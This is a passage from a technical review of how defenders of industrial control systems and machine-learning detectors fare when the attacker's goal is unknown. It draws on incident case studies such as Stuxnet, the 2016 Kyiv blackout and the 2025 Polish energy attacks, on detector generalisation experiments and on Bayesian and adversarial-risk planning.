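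Ehrenberg and colleagues measured the overstatement more directly by keeping the attacker's abilities fixed and changing only its goal. The adversarially trained classifier scored 45.5% against an all-out attacker, but averaged 69.9% against attackers who each wanted one particular wrong answer for each class. Accuracy ranged from 59.8% to 77.3% depending on which wrong answers the attacker wanted. Training a classifier against the correct goal raised its accuracy under attack by roughly another 6 to 10 points on average.

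A defender who drops the zero-sum model, though, needs information that the worst-case bound doesn't require. Brückner and Scheffer recommend their approach when the defender can expect the attacker to minimise its own cost function, and Rios Insua and colleagues point out that the approach also assumes the defender knows those costs perfectly. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested a classifier trained with the wrong goal in mind. Against the least favourable of the other single-answer goals, it did worse than a classifier given ordinary adversarial training. Spreading some of the training across other goals narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

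A rough idea of the goal was safer to use than a precise guess. In one test, the defender assumed only that the attacker wanted the model to confuse animals with vehicles, without assuming which animal or vehicle. Accuracy on untouched images rose from 79.8% to 85.1%, and accuracy against the strongest attacker of that type rose from 67.4% to 73.4%. Against an attacker who would accept any error, accuracy fell from 45.5% to 33.4%.

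## How well have defenders understood the goals of real attacks on industrial systems?

Defenders who cannot cover every attack equally well need an idea of what attackers want, and past incidents are the obvious source. Investigators have usually established how the attackers got in and which devices they damaged, but have been slower and less certain about what the attackers hoped to achieve. At one Polish power plant in 2025, the staff did not at first realise that anyone had attacked them.

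As far as published accounts show, nobody manipulated a machine-learning model in any of the incidents below. The incidents are evidence about the goals of people who attack industrial plants and how well investigators can determine those goals, but not about how machine-learning models fail.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was the first confirmed malware made for an industrial control system. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a 2017 report by the industrial security company Dragos, briefly describes it. Its Windows component became notorious for exploiting four previously unknown flaws. Another component served the attackers' goal. It was written for the Siemens equipment that set the speed of uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, and it contained speeds at which a centrifuge would burst from its casing.

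Analysts had to study the code for a long time before they could firmly establish the attack's immediate goal. Investigators can learn a lot about the purpose of an attack built around one plant, because its details make sense only if the attacker wanted a particular machine to fail in a particular way. Dragos judged that nobody could reasonably reuse Stuxnet elsewhere. More general tools provide less evidence of what the attacker wanted.

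### Kyiv, 2016

In December 2015, attackers cut power to more than 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for up to six hours. They used the companies' own control software, then wiped computers and ruined communication devices to slow the recovery. The goal looked obvious, and most people assumed that a second attack a year later had the same one.

The second attack came on 17 December 2016, when malware opened the circuit breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv. About a fifth of the city's residents lost power, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024). Power returned after about an hour.

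The malware had four modules for controlling breakers, each written for a different communication protocol, and a wiper that deleted files and stopped computers from restarting. Dragos, relying on an analysis by the antivirus company ESET, thought one module could also make open breakers look closed on the operators' screens. The malware also included a tool that could make a Siemens protective relay stop responding. Protective relays detect dangerous currents and frequencies and automatically open breakers before equipment burns out.

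At first, the blackout seemed too small for such elaborate software. ESET's *Industroyer* (2017) mentions that security experts considered the attack a large-scale test, though ESET did not commit to that view. Dragos also thought many elements looked more like a proof of concept. It concluded that the software's only real use was to cause outages, which might last hours or a few days even if the attackers hit several sites at once.

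Dragos had not obtained the relay tool when it wrote its analysis. It suggested that disabling relays could spread an outage from one substation to others, and it treated the tool as an optional part of the attack. ESET had described the tool, but its role was "not fully understood at the time" (Greenberg, 2019, *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*).

In 2019, Dragos published a reassessment by its researcher Joe Slowik, who argued that the blackout was only the first stage of a more ambitious attack. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* gives the steps of the argument:

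1. The malware opens the breakers and cuts the power.
2. The wiper deletes configuration files, which makes recovery harder.
3. The relay tool disables the protective relays.
4. The operators restore the power. With no protection against excess current, a surge can damage the transmission equipment.

The third step failed because the tool contained coding errors. The attackers also reached fewer of the utility's control systems than they intended. Slowik thought the outage might have lasted for months if everything had worked.

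Slowik and the earlier analysts were trying to explain why such sophisticated malware caused only a one-hour blackout. If the attack was a test, that would explain its limited effect. Slowik argues instead that the attackers intended to do much more but wrote faulty code. The difference matters to operators because they should normally restore power as fast as they safely can after a blackout. If Slowik is right and the relay tool had worked, staff who hurried to close the breakers would have carried out the last step of the attack.

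Slowik's account is plausible, but it rests on the order of the steps and the presence of the tool. The attackers could have used the same tool at the same point to spread the outage, as Dragos suggested in 2017, or as part of a rehearsal. Slowik presented physical damage as the most likely intention but acknowledged that other safeguards in the grid might have prevented it.

### Poland, December 2025

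On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, attackers struck energy sites across Poland. The national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, published its first account of the attacks a month later and a second in August 2026.

| Target | What the attackers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Loaded corrupted firmware onto controllers, deleted system files, reset communication devices | Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but generation continued |
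| Large heat and power plant with nearly 500,000 heating customers | Stole passwords and data, then launched a wiper on the internal network | Security software stopped the wiper after it had started on more than 100 machines |
| Smaller heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents | Stopped industrial controllers and locked them with a password | A turbine and the water treatment system shut down briefly, but heating continued |

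They also attacked a manufacturing company, which CERT Polska regards as a target of opportunity with no link to the others.

CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the first account, calls the attacks "purely destructive" and compares them to arson. Good evidence supports this. The wipers destroyed data, and nobody demanded a ransom. At the wind farms, the attackers gave communication devices new passwords and unreachable network addresses, which makes little sense except as a way to slow repairs.

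The comparison with arson fits what the attackers did to the equipment, but does not explain what they wanted to happen to the grid. Most industrial devices that lose contact with the control room keep running in their last known state, so the wind farms kept generating. According to The Record, a security news site, researchers at Dragos, which was helping with the response, were unsure whether the hackers tried to send operating commands or "focused solely on disabling communications". SecurityWeek reports that Dragos found the attack rushed and opportunistic, without the coordinated sequence of the Ukrainian blackouts.

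CERT Polska thought that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 would not have destabilised the national grid. This is evidence against a national blackout as the goal only if the attackers knew it, and investigators cannot observe what the attackers believed about the grid.

Public statements did not settle the matter either. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk, according to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, but a senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. In July 2026, the UK and the European Union formally blamed a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) for attempted sabotage, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

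Technical analysts disagree about which group was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely overlapped with those of a group often called Dragonfly. Dragos attributes the attack with moderate confidence to ELECTRUM, which it also blames for the 2016 Kyiv attack. At the end of July 2026, MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026) still listed both attributions, one pointing to the FSB and the other to Russian military intelligence. One of the wipers did not help identify the group, because a language model had probably written most of it and it had no distinctive features.

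This disagreement affects what analysts infer about the attacker's goal. ELECTRUM has caused blackouts before, so analysts who blame it have reason to suspect that it tried to cause another and failed. Those who blame Dragonfly have to explain why a group with a reputation for spying began destroying things.

### A shutdown blamed on a contractor

At about 7 a.m. on the day of the Polish attacks, the steam turbine and the water treatment system at the smaller heat and power plant shut down. Contractors were doing maintenance there, and the plant's managers assumed one of the engineers had made a mistake. They reported the event for information only. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks that day and investigated anyway. After more than three months of work, it published its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

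The attackers had entered through a wind farm's firewall and reached a cellular router. From there they crossed a private mobile network to a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password. They explored the plant's network for about a week. On 29 December they switched Siemens controllers to stop mode and set a password so that staff could not restart them or change their programs.

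The plant's staff began recovery work at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the backups. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs, and Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover them. The attackers then damaged the controller they had used as a gateway and reset the router and firewall behind it.

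As a result, parts of the attack have no settled explanation. On Christmas Day the attackers connected to three of the plant's controllers. CERT Polska could not determine exactly why, though it thinks they were probably preparing for the attack. On 29 December they also opened the administration pages of two variable-frequency drives, which control the speed of electric motors. Nobody knows what they did there, if anything. A dangerous change to a motor's speed would suggest that they wanted to damage machinery, but they may only have looked at the settings, which would be little evidence of any particular goal.

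The password shows that the attackers meant the controllers to stay stopped. They may have wanted to cut off the heating in midwinter, to damage equipment, or just to cause trouble at as many sites as they could reach.

This attack was easy to mistake for an accident because the attackers used functions that engineers also use. Engineers sometimes need to stop a controller, and a badly timed stop looks much the same whoever orders it. Defenders can also make the opposite mistake and see an attack where there was none. In 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an intruder had tampered with the town's water treatment plant, but later accounts raised doubts about whether there had been an intruder. If there was no intruder, the incident provides no evidence about what attackers want.

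### Access before purpose

Intruders were active at the larger Polish heat and power plant between March and July 2025. They took screenshots, browsed machines whose names included "scada" (a common term for industrial control systems), and copied the database that held the organisation's passwords. Similar activity resumed late in the year and ended with the wiper. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were responsible for both periods of activity, although the consistent interest in industrial systems suggests it.

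A defender who had discovered the intruders in July would have had little evidence of their goal. Both spies and saboteurs would have taken the same screenshots and passwords. The wiper may not have existed yet, because the earliest copies have a compilation date of 26 December, three days before the attack. An attacker can forge such a date, but CERT Polska found that it fits the likely course of events. The intruders may have planned the destruction since the spring or decided on it in December.

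Dragonfly's history shows the same problem over a longer period. In 2017, Dragos described the group's earlier campaign, which had reached an estimated 2,000 or more industrial sites, as "focused entirely on espionage". It added that the stolen data was the kind an attacker would want when designing later attacks. CERT Polska says the Polish attack is the first destructive activity publicly attributed to the group. If the attribution is correct, either Dragonfly's goal changed or espionage was never its only goal. Defenders face a similar question today about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that has held access to American infrastructure without visibly using it.

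Operators who find an intruder at this stage therefore have to decide how to respond before they know the attacker's goal. This is probably the best time to act, since the attacker has not yet done any physical harm. The lack of visible damage is poor evidence that the attacker doesn't want to cause any.

### Effects that differ from intentions

The 2016 attack on Kyiv may have fallen far short of its goal because of programming errors. Smaller mistakes also limited the damage in Poland. At the smaller heat plant, the attackers tried to reach a second make of motor drive but used the wrong network port, probably because they hadn't explored thoroughly enough. An analyst who judged their goals only by the machines that stopped would have missed this attempt.

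An attack can also do more than the attacker intended. *Intelligent Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (Sá, Prado and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks that stop a physical process from attacks that quietly degrade it, for example by wearing out equipment. Both may use the same methods, such as delaying or dropping messages or inserting false data. To degrade a process without stopping it, an attacker needs an accurate model of how the plant behaves. Otherwise, the plant may react unexpectedly, and an attack meant to be subtle can cause a shutdown.

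Shutdowns are hard to interpret. In 2017, investigators found the Triton malware in a plant's safety controller after the plant had shut down. It is still unclear whether the attackers wanted to shut the plant down or set off the safety system by mistake while preparing something worse. A defender who assumes the shutdown was the goal may prepare for lost production when the real danger was an accident with the safety system disabled.

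### Which attacks get studied

CERT Polska examined the smaller heat plant's report because other attacks happened on the same day. It could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran older software that kept its event log through a factory reset, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. A similar but isolated attack might still be recorded as a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska now urges operators to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed incidents, which goes further than the EU's NIS2 security law requires.

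Investigators also need time and a reason to look closely. UC Santa Cruz describes a 2024 paper as the first study of how the malware used in the 2016 and 2022 attacks on Ukraine's grid interacted with the grid's physical equipment. By then, the 2016 attack was more than seven years old and among the most famous in the field. Small energy sites are likely to get less attention, since Dragos notes that many of them fall below the thresholds in regulations written for larger facilities.

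We cannot tell from the well-documented cases how common each goal is, or how many attackers stay hidden until the end, because such attackers rarely enter the record. Sabotage is easier to notice than spying or slow degradation, and an operator might blame old age for a pump that an attacker had worn out. The cases do show that some attackers are willing to be noticed. In Kyiv and Poland, the attackers hid while they prepared and then acted openly, and one of the Polish wipers made no attempt to conceal itself from antivirus software. A defence designed only for stealthy attacks would not have accounted for these attackers.

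Defenders can avoid these disputes by recording what happened and leaving out what the attacker wanted. *XPhysICS* (Park, Paul and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method for checking whether a threat documented at one plant could apply at another. For each of 83 threats, it records the type of physical effect, the components involved, the signals needed to observe the effect, and the supporting evidence, but not the attacker's goal. An engineer can use such a record to check whether a tank could overflow without first deciding why someone would want it to. However, a record organised around physical effects can understate an attack that partly failed. It could list Kyiv as a one-hour outage and miss the attempt to disable the relays, which may have been the main purpose of the attack.

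## How do defences perform against attacks they were not built for?

There are too few records of real incidents to train a detector on, so researchers mostly use attacks they stage themselves. A real attacker may do something nobody staged. To find out how much this matters, researchers withhold some attacks while building a defence, then test the finished defence against them. Most defences do much worse against these unforeseen attacks. The results are harder to apply to unforeseen goals, because the experiments rarely change the attacker's goal while keeping everything else the same.

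### Leaving one kind of attack out

By 2022, papers on machine-learning detectors for industrial networks were reporting detection rates above 99%. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) argued that the usual test was too easy. In that test, researchers trained a detector on a random 80% of a recording of network traffic and tested it on the rest. Both parts contained packets from the same attacks, so a detector could score well by memorising what each attack looked like.

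Kus and colleagues ran three published detectors on traffic from a gas pipeline testbed with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. The detectors were a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), a support vector machine and a recurrent neural network. The recorded traffic contains 274,628 packets, about 22% of which come from 35 types of attack in seven categories.

They then removed one category at a time from the training data and measured how many of its packets each detector still caught.

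| Category left out of training | What the attacker does | Detection without training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and complex response injection | Sends false pressure readings and setpoints | Fell by 16 to 52 percentage points |
| State commands, parameter commands, denial of service | Switches devices, changes settings, floods a device with invalid messages | Below 30% for the random forest and the neural network |
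| Function-code attacks | Sends types of command the plant never normally uses | Nearly 100% for the random forest and neural network, 54.1% for the support vector machine |
| Reconnaissance | Scans for devices and their functions | A moderate fall for two detectors, but down to 28.4% for the support vector machine |

Kus and colleagues summarise the worst results as detection rates between 3.2% and 14.7% for some types of attack. The body of the paper reports a lower rate for the random forest, which caught 2.2% of parameter commands when it had not trained on them, compared with 97.8% when it had.

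A second test, in which each detector trained on normal traffic and a single category of attack, helps explain which attacks survived. A random forest trained only on simple false readings caught 55.0% of the complex ones, compared with 55.8% when it trained on everything except the complex ones, so the other five categories added almost nothing. Training on function-code attacks likewise helped detectors catch reconnaissance, and vice versa, since both use codes that never appear in normal operation.

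How similar two attacks looked to a person was a poor guide to whether a detector trained on one would catch the other. Three of the attacks send random pressure values, and the dataset's documentation describes them identically. Two send absurd values, such as 0 or $6.9 \times 10^{31}$, while the third mostly sends plausible ones, such as 7.52. All three detectors did badly on the third attack unless they had trained on it. A random forest trained only on that attack, however, caught many of the other attacks.

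Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors had mainly learned signatures of known attacks, even though anomaly detection was supposed to improve on signature matching. Their evidence comes from three detectors and one small testbed. They tried to add detectors from four other papers, but their requests received only one reply, a refusal, and they could not reproduce those papers' results themselves.

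Newer tests on other data have found similar drops. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) withheld two families of attack from detectors for ordinary computer networks. The detectors caught none of the 159 withheld connections. Their weighted F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test traffic was harmless. Of the 159 connections, 157 came from a botnet that communicates infrequently, so the result is little evidence about the other family.

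*SAGE* (2025) tested a defence that chooses its response according to the kind of evasion it recognises. Some of the test data came from industrial internet-connected devices. Withholding one kind of evasion from training sharply reduced performance on that kind, but the average across all kinds stayed fairly stable. *SAGE* treats the stable average as evidence of robustness, which is reasonable if attackers pick their methods at random. However, an attacker who can try several methods will settle on the one that works.

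### Detectors that learn only normal operation

An anomaly detector trained only on normal operation does not depend on a list of attacks. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* explains that this approach suits industrial plants because their behaviour is repetitive and normal data is easier to collect than varied attack data. The paper finds no type of detector that is best everywhere.

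Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 such detectors on a simulated chemical plant and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. He altered recordings of normal operation to imitate attacks, using nine kinds of disturbance for the real facility and seven for the simulator. He fixed the false-alarm rate in advance. A detector that makes one decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and 1% means about 29.

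At the stricter rate, the best of the older statistical methods flagged essentially every altered sample for six of the seven disturbances on the simulator and seven of the nine on the real facility. The neural networks did much worse on the real facility than on the simulator. The better of the two flagged about 90% or more of altered samples for two disturbances on the simulator, but never more than 12% on the real facility, so an operator could not have relied on simulator results to choose a neural detector.

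Every detector missed the replay of old readings, the attack that watermarking is designed to catch. Each replayed reading is normal, so a detector that has learned only what normal readings look like cannot flag it.

The results also show that a detector trained without attack data can still detect some attacks better than others. One of the 11 detectors looks for sudden changes in how fast a reading moves. It did no better than chance when the attack added a constant to a sensor's readings, because this leaves the differences between successive readings unchanged. It did worse than chance when the attack froze a sensor at an extreme value, because a frozen sensor's readings vary less than normal ones. A standard method that compares the levels of readings separated the same frozen sensor from normal data perfectly. An engineer who picks a detector trained without attack data still has to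 decide which departures from normal it should detect.

Detectors trained on labelled attacks can catch anomalies that detectors trained only on normal data miss. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) compared both kinds on SWaT's data. Two models trained only on normal data barely reacted to one short anomaly that the attack-trained models clearly detected. However, one attack-trained model produced long blocks of false alarms during normal operation, while another produced only isolated ones. Attack labels helped here, but the attacks in SWaT's data come from one team's staged campaign, so later attacks resemble earlier ones more than a defender can count on.

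None of Blakely's disturbances adapts to the detector, and he warns that an attacker who can query the detector, or who seeks the greatest effect below its threshold, is a stronger threat than any he tested. Like the stealthy attackers described earlier, such an attacker can keep changes small and consistent with one another. How much staying below the threshold limits attackers depends on their goal. An attacker who needs a tank to overflow within minutes will find it hard to do so undetected, but the threshold may barely limit one who is content to wear out a pump over a year.

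### Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers

Researchers on image recognition met the same problem earlier. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced ImageNet-UA, a test in which a model faces six kinds of attack that its designers are asked not to train on. Some of them add carefully designed fog, snow or textured noise, and another warps the image. The score for one attack $A$ on a model $M$ is

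$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the model's accuracies under the attack at six strengths $\epsilon_k$. The denominator is the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training with the same attack achieved. A score of 100 means that the model does as well as one trained against the attack. The overall score is the average over the six attacks.

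An ordinary model scored 14.0 overall on the six withheld attacks. The most common form of adversarial training, which limits how far any single pixel can change, raised this to 42.3. Training against larger pixel changes raised the score against pixel changes from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the overall score to 37.5. Kang and colleagues took this as a sign that the training had fitted the model to one attack at the expense of others. Limiting the total size of the change across the image instead gave the best overall score in their comparison of the two limits, 50.7.

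Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, defined the idea precisely. Let $N(x)$ be the set of altered versions of an input $x$ that an attacker can produce. Adversarial training of a model $f$ minimises $L_N(f)$, the average over inputs of the largest loss $\ell$ that this attacker can cause.

The defender trains against a source set $S$, but the real attacker has a target set $T$. The attacker is unforeseen if $T$ contains everything in $S$ and more. The generalisation gap is the loss against the real attacker minus the loss $\hat{L}_S(f)$ that the defender measured on its training data, and it splits into two parts:

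$$L_T(f) - \hat{L}_S(f) = \big[L_T(f) - L_S(f)\big] + \big[L_S(f) - \hat{L}_S(f)\big]$$

The second bracket is the usual error from training on a limited sample. The first is the extra loss from having prepared for too weak an attacker. Under some smoothness conditions, this extra loss is at most a constant times the model's *variation* over $T$. Variation is the largest distance between the model's internal features for any two versions of the same input that the attacker can make, averaged over inputs. The extra loss from the wider set is therefore small if the model's features barely change between these versions.

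A defender can't measure variation over an unknown set of attacks $T$. Dai and colleagues instead penalise variation over a known set $S$ during training, which helps if low variation over $S$ goes with low variation over $T$. In their experiments, this often improved accuracy against unforeseen attacks. The proof that it will do so assumes a relationship between the two variations, which the defender can't check for an attack it has never seen.

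### Training against many attacks

A defender can also add each new attack to the training data as it becomes known. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, using four attacks on CIFAR-10's small photographs. They trained the model first against small overall changes to the image, then against an attack that warps the image, one that limits the change to each pixel, and finally one that shifts colours. They also added a penalty when an attack moved the model's raw class scores far from their values on the untouched image.

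The table gives accuracy in per cent at the first two stages. An image counts in the last column only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

| Training | Small overall changes | Warping | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack only | 69.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| First attack only, with penalty | 69.8 | 48.2 | 31.3 |
| Then updated on warping | 45.5 | 54.5 | 5.9 |
| Then updated on warping, both stages with penalty | 62.2 | 61.5 | 21.1 |

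Without the penalty, the model had almost no protection against warping until it was trained on warping, and then it lost about 24 points against the attack it had already been trained on. The penalty greatly reduced both problems. The update still reduced accuracy under all four attacks from 31.3% to 21.1%, so updating a model against one attack can leave it weaker overall.

After all four stages, a version that also trained again on earlier attacks reached 34.9%. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image reached 37.4% but took 61 hours instead of 27. On two other image collections, training from scratch did better than updating. In a test with 12 attacks, the models had trained on only one, and none of those in the main comparison classified more than 8.4% of images correctly under all 12.

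Training against a wider range of attacks sometimes protects against attacks outside that range. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) studied attacks on systems that recognise faked images. In one setting, training against a single strong attack cut the attackers' success rate from 99.6% to 20.2%, and training against a more varied set cut it further. Training against all but one of the attacks still helped against the one left out. However, all the attacks had the same goal of getting an image past the detector.

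Combining attacks in training does not always help. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which considers 21 attacks, found that training against attacks with a strict size limit improved robustness to most attacks that alter an image's visible content. Training against the content-altering attacks, however, tended to reduce robustness to the size-limited ones. The paper argues that for some pairs of attacks, improving robustness to one inevitably reduces robustness to the other under fixed training conditions. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the gains from multi-attack training and several related approaches as limited so far.

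### Generating attacks for industrial detectors

Industrial researchers have fewer attacks to train on, so several groups now generate them. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) started from 36 attacks that experts had designed for SWaT. The researchers used association rule mining, which shops use to find products people buy together, to extract rules linking the states of 15 sensors and actuators. One rule opens the inlet valve while water is flowing in and the valve to the next stage is closed. When the researchers applied it to the plant, the tank's level kept rising towards an overflow.

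The method produced 835,020 candidate rules. Discarding those that also described normal operation left 117,960. Of 24 chosen at random and launched on the plant, 19 had a real effect, such as overfilling a tank or overdosing chemicals. Two had no visible effect in the few minutes allowed, and three matched what the plant was already doing.

The rules are less varied than their number suggests, because many combine the same 15 components in different ways. Umer and colleagues also looked for new ways to achieve goals like those of the original 36 attacks. They had not yet used the rules to train or assess a detector. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) did this with 112,480 generated samples, which it combined with normal SWaT data to train several classifiers. It tested the classifiers on the plant's original attack recordings, and two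 of them raised no false alarms on 396,019 normal records.

Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, made attack generation and training a single loop called Evo-Defender:

1. An automated attacker searches for manipulations that differ from earlier ones and push the plant towards its safety limits.
2. The system carries out the chosen manipulation on the plant and checks whether the detector judged it correctly.
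3. The detector trains on its mistakes, together with a small set of earlier examples so that it doesn't forget them.
4. The attacker tries again, and the loop continues until the detector performs well consistently.

The tests used a simulated chemical plant and a real robotic arm that stacks plastic blocks. On the chemical plant, the new detector caught 89 of 103 new attacks and raised false alarms in 7 of the 103 runs. Three existing designs, which compare predictions with measurements, caught all 103 but raised false alarms in more than a third of the runs. On the robotic arm, the new detector caught 38 of 44 attacks, compared with 14 for the best of the others, and none of the detectors raised a false alarm.

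These are large gains, but the new attacks came from the same generator as the training attacks. How Hu and colleagues label attacks matters even more when the attacker's goal is unknown. On the chemical plant, an attack succeeds if it forces a shutdown within the time limit. If the plant keeps running, the system labels the recording as normal and treats an alarm as a mistake to correct. An attacker who wanted to waste raw materials or slowly spoil the product might never cause a shutdown, in which case the detector would learn to ignore the attack.

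### A new technique, a new capability or a new goal

An attack can be unforeseen in its technique, the capability it requires or its goal, and these tests tend not to distinguish the three. Suppose an attacker controls only a tank's level sensor and wants the tank to overflow. Using different software to find or send the false readings would be a new technique, and taking over the inlet valve as well would be a new capability. Keeping the same software and access but trying to run the tank dry would be a new goal. In the notation used earlier, a new capability enlarges the set $\Phi$ and a new goal changes the score $\mathcal{A}$. A new technique changes only how the attacker finds or carries out a manipulation.

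Most of the experiments vary the first two. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests new techniques by strictly separating training and test data, so that detectors face known categories of attack carried out with unfamiliar tools. In ImageNet-UA, the attacker gains new ways to alter an image but always tries to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. The 2022 theory enlarges the attacker's set and keeps the loss $\ell$ the same. By its definition, an attacker with a new goal but no new abilities is not unforeseen, because the worst case over $S$ already covers it.

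That reassurance applies to defences trained against the worst manipulation in a set. The detectors that Kus and colleagues tested learned from a sample of attacks staged with particular goals, and a different goal would lead to a different sample. The pipeline experiment includes attacks with different goals, since a scan gathers information while a flood of invalid messages disrupts a device. But the two attacks also use different messages, so nobody can tell how much of a drop in detection is due to the goal.

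A detector works only from readings and messages, so a new attacker goal can affect detection only if it leads the attacker to send something different. The detector will probably catch a new attack that resembles one in its training data, but the results of Kus and colleagues suggest that the detection rate could fall sharply for one that doesn't. The experiments don't measure how often a new goal leads to an unfamiliar attack. The closest evidence is still the work of Ehrenberg and colleagues on images, where training a defence for the wrong goal could be worse than training it for no particular goal.

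A similar experiment for a plant seems feasible with existing tools. Every attacker would control the same few sensors in a simulated plant, with the same limits on each reading, and use the same search program and computing time. Only the score used to rate their attacks would differ. One attacker might try to cause a shutdown, another to waste raw material, and a third to move a valve as many times as possible to wear it out. For each goal $g$, the researchers would generate the same number of attacks and train a detector $f_g$ on them.

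Let $D_h(f)$ be the share of attacks with goal $h$ that detector $f$ catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. The loss from having trained on the wrong goal is

$$D_h(f_h) - D_h(f_g)$$

The first term is needed because some goals lead to attacks that are harder to detect regardless of how the detector was trained. In a hypothetical example, a detector trained on shutdown attacks catches 90% of shutdown attacks but only 40% of attacks that waste material. A detector trained on the wasteful attacks catches 70% of them. Training on the wrong goal therefore accounts for 30 points of the 50-point drop, and the other 20 points arise because wasteful attacks are harder to catch.

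Two comparison runs would put that figure in context. One would change the search program but keep the same goal, and the other would give the attacker one more sensor. The researchers should also include a detector trained only on normal operation. Its training assumes no attacker goal, but its detection rate may still vary between goals. They would have to label every manipulated run as an attack, including those in which the plant keeps running. Finally, each attacker should search again with the detector in place, because the first round would show only which goals happen to produce inconspicuous attacks, not which attackers could hide if they tried.

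## Can a defender plan with probabilities over possible goals?

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal may still think some goals more likely than others. With two possible goals, as in the earlier choice between guarding against overpressure or a shutdown, the defender needs only one probability to choose. Game theorists have a standard way to extend this reasoning to many possible attackers, and researchers have applied it to spam filters, alarm thresholds and sensor placement. Its usefulness depends on where the probabilities come from and how much the chosen defence changes when they are wrong.

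### Attacker types and a prior

In 1967 John Harsanyi introduced a way to analyse games whose players do not know one another's aims. He replaced the single unknown opponent with a list of possible opponents, called types, and gave each type a probability. If the target is a water tank, one type of attacker might want to make the tank overflow, another to run a pump dry, and a third to cause a week of false alarms. The attacker knows its own type, but the defender knows only the probabilities, which make up the defender's prior.

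Let $\pi_g$ be the probability of the attacker with goal $g$, and let $u_g(d,a)$ be what that attacker gains from manipulation $a$ against defence $d$. As before, $L(d,a)$ is the defender's loss. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium consists of one defence $d^*$ and one attack $a_g^*$ for each type, such that

$$d^* \in \arg\min_{d} \sum_g \pi_g\, L(d, a_g^*) \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_g^* \in \arg\max_{a \in \Phi} u_g(d^*, a) \;\text{ for every } g$$

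The defender chooses the defence that works best on average over the types, and each type chooses its best response to that defence. If either side chooses at random, $L$ and $u_g$ stand for averages. The list of types can also include a harmless one that gains nothing from any action. It represents a period without an attack, when the only drawback of a sensitive alarm is false alarms.

The definition makes a strong assumption, which game theorists call a common prior. Each attacker type must predict $d^*$ to work out its best attack, and it has to know the prior to do so. The attacker must therefore know how likely the defender thinks each type is, and the defender must know that the attacker knows this. Rios Insua and colleagues reject this assumption as unrealistic in security, where opponents hide what they know and want. They also warn that a solution computed from one exact set of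 assumed preferences may be fragile if the assumptions are slightly off.

### Forecasting an attacker without a common prior

Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, advises only the defender. The defender doesn't need an equilibrium for this, just a forecast of what the attacker will do, and it gets one by simulating the attacker's decision:

1. Write down the attacker's decision as the defender sees it, including the manipulations available, what the attacker might gain from each, and how likely the attacker thinks each is to work.
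2. Put a probability distribution on every gain and belief that the defender doesn't know.
3. Draw one value from each distribution and compute the best attack for an attacker with those values.
4. Repeat this $K$ times for each possible defence $d$. The share of draws in which attack $a$ comes out best is the forecast $\hat{p}(a \mid d)$.
5. Choose the defence with the best expected result, which in terms of losses means

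$$d^* \in \arg\min_d \sum_a \hat{p}(a \mid d)\, L(d,a)$$

In an example with invented numbers, an attacker can try to flood a tank or run it dry, and either attack succeeds if the tank is unprotected. The defender loses 10 from a flood and 6 from a dry pump. It doesn't know what the attacker wants, so it treats the attacker's gain as equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10 for a flood and from 0 to 6 for a dry pump. The defender can install only one device, which halves the chance of success for one of the two attacks. The attacker sees the device and picks the attack with the higher expected gain.

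| Defence | Draws in which the attacker tries a flood | Draws in which it tries to run the tank dry | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 8.80 |
| Device against flooding | 42% | 58% | 5.58 |
| Device against running dry | 85% | 15% | 8.95 |

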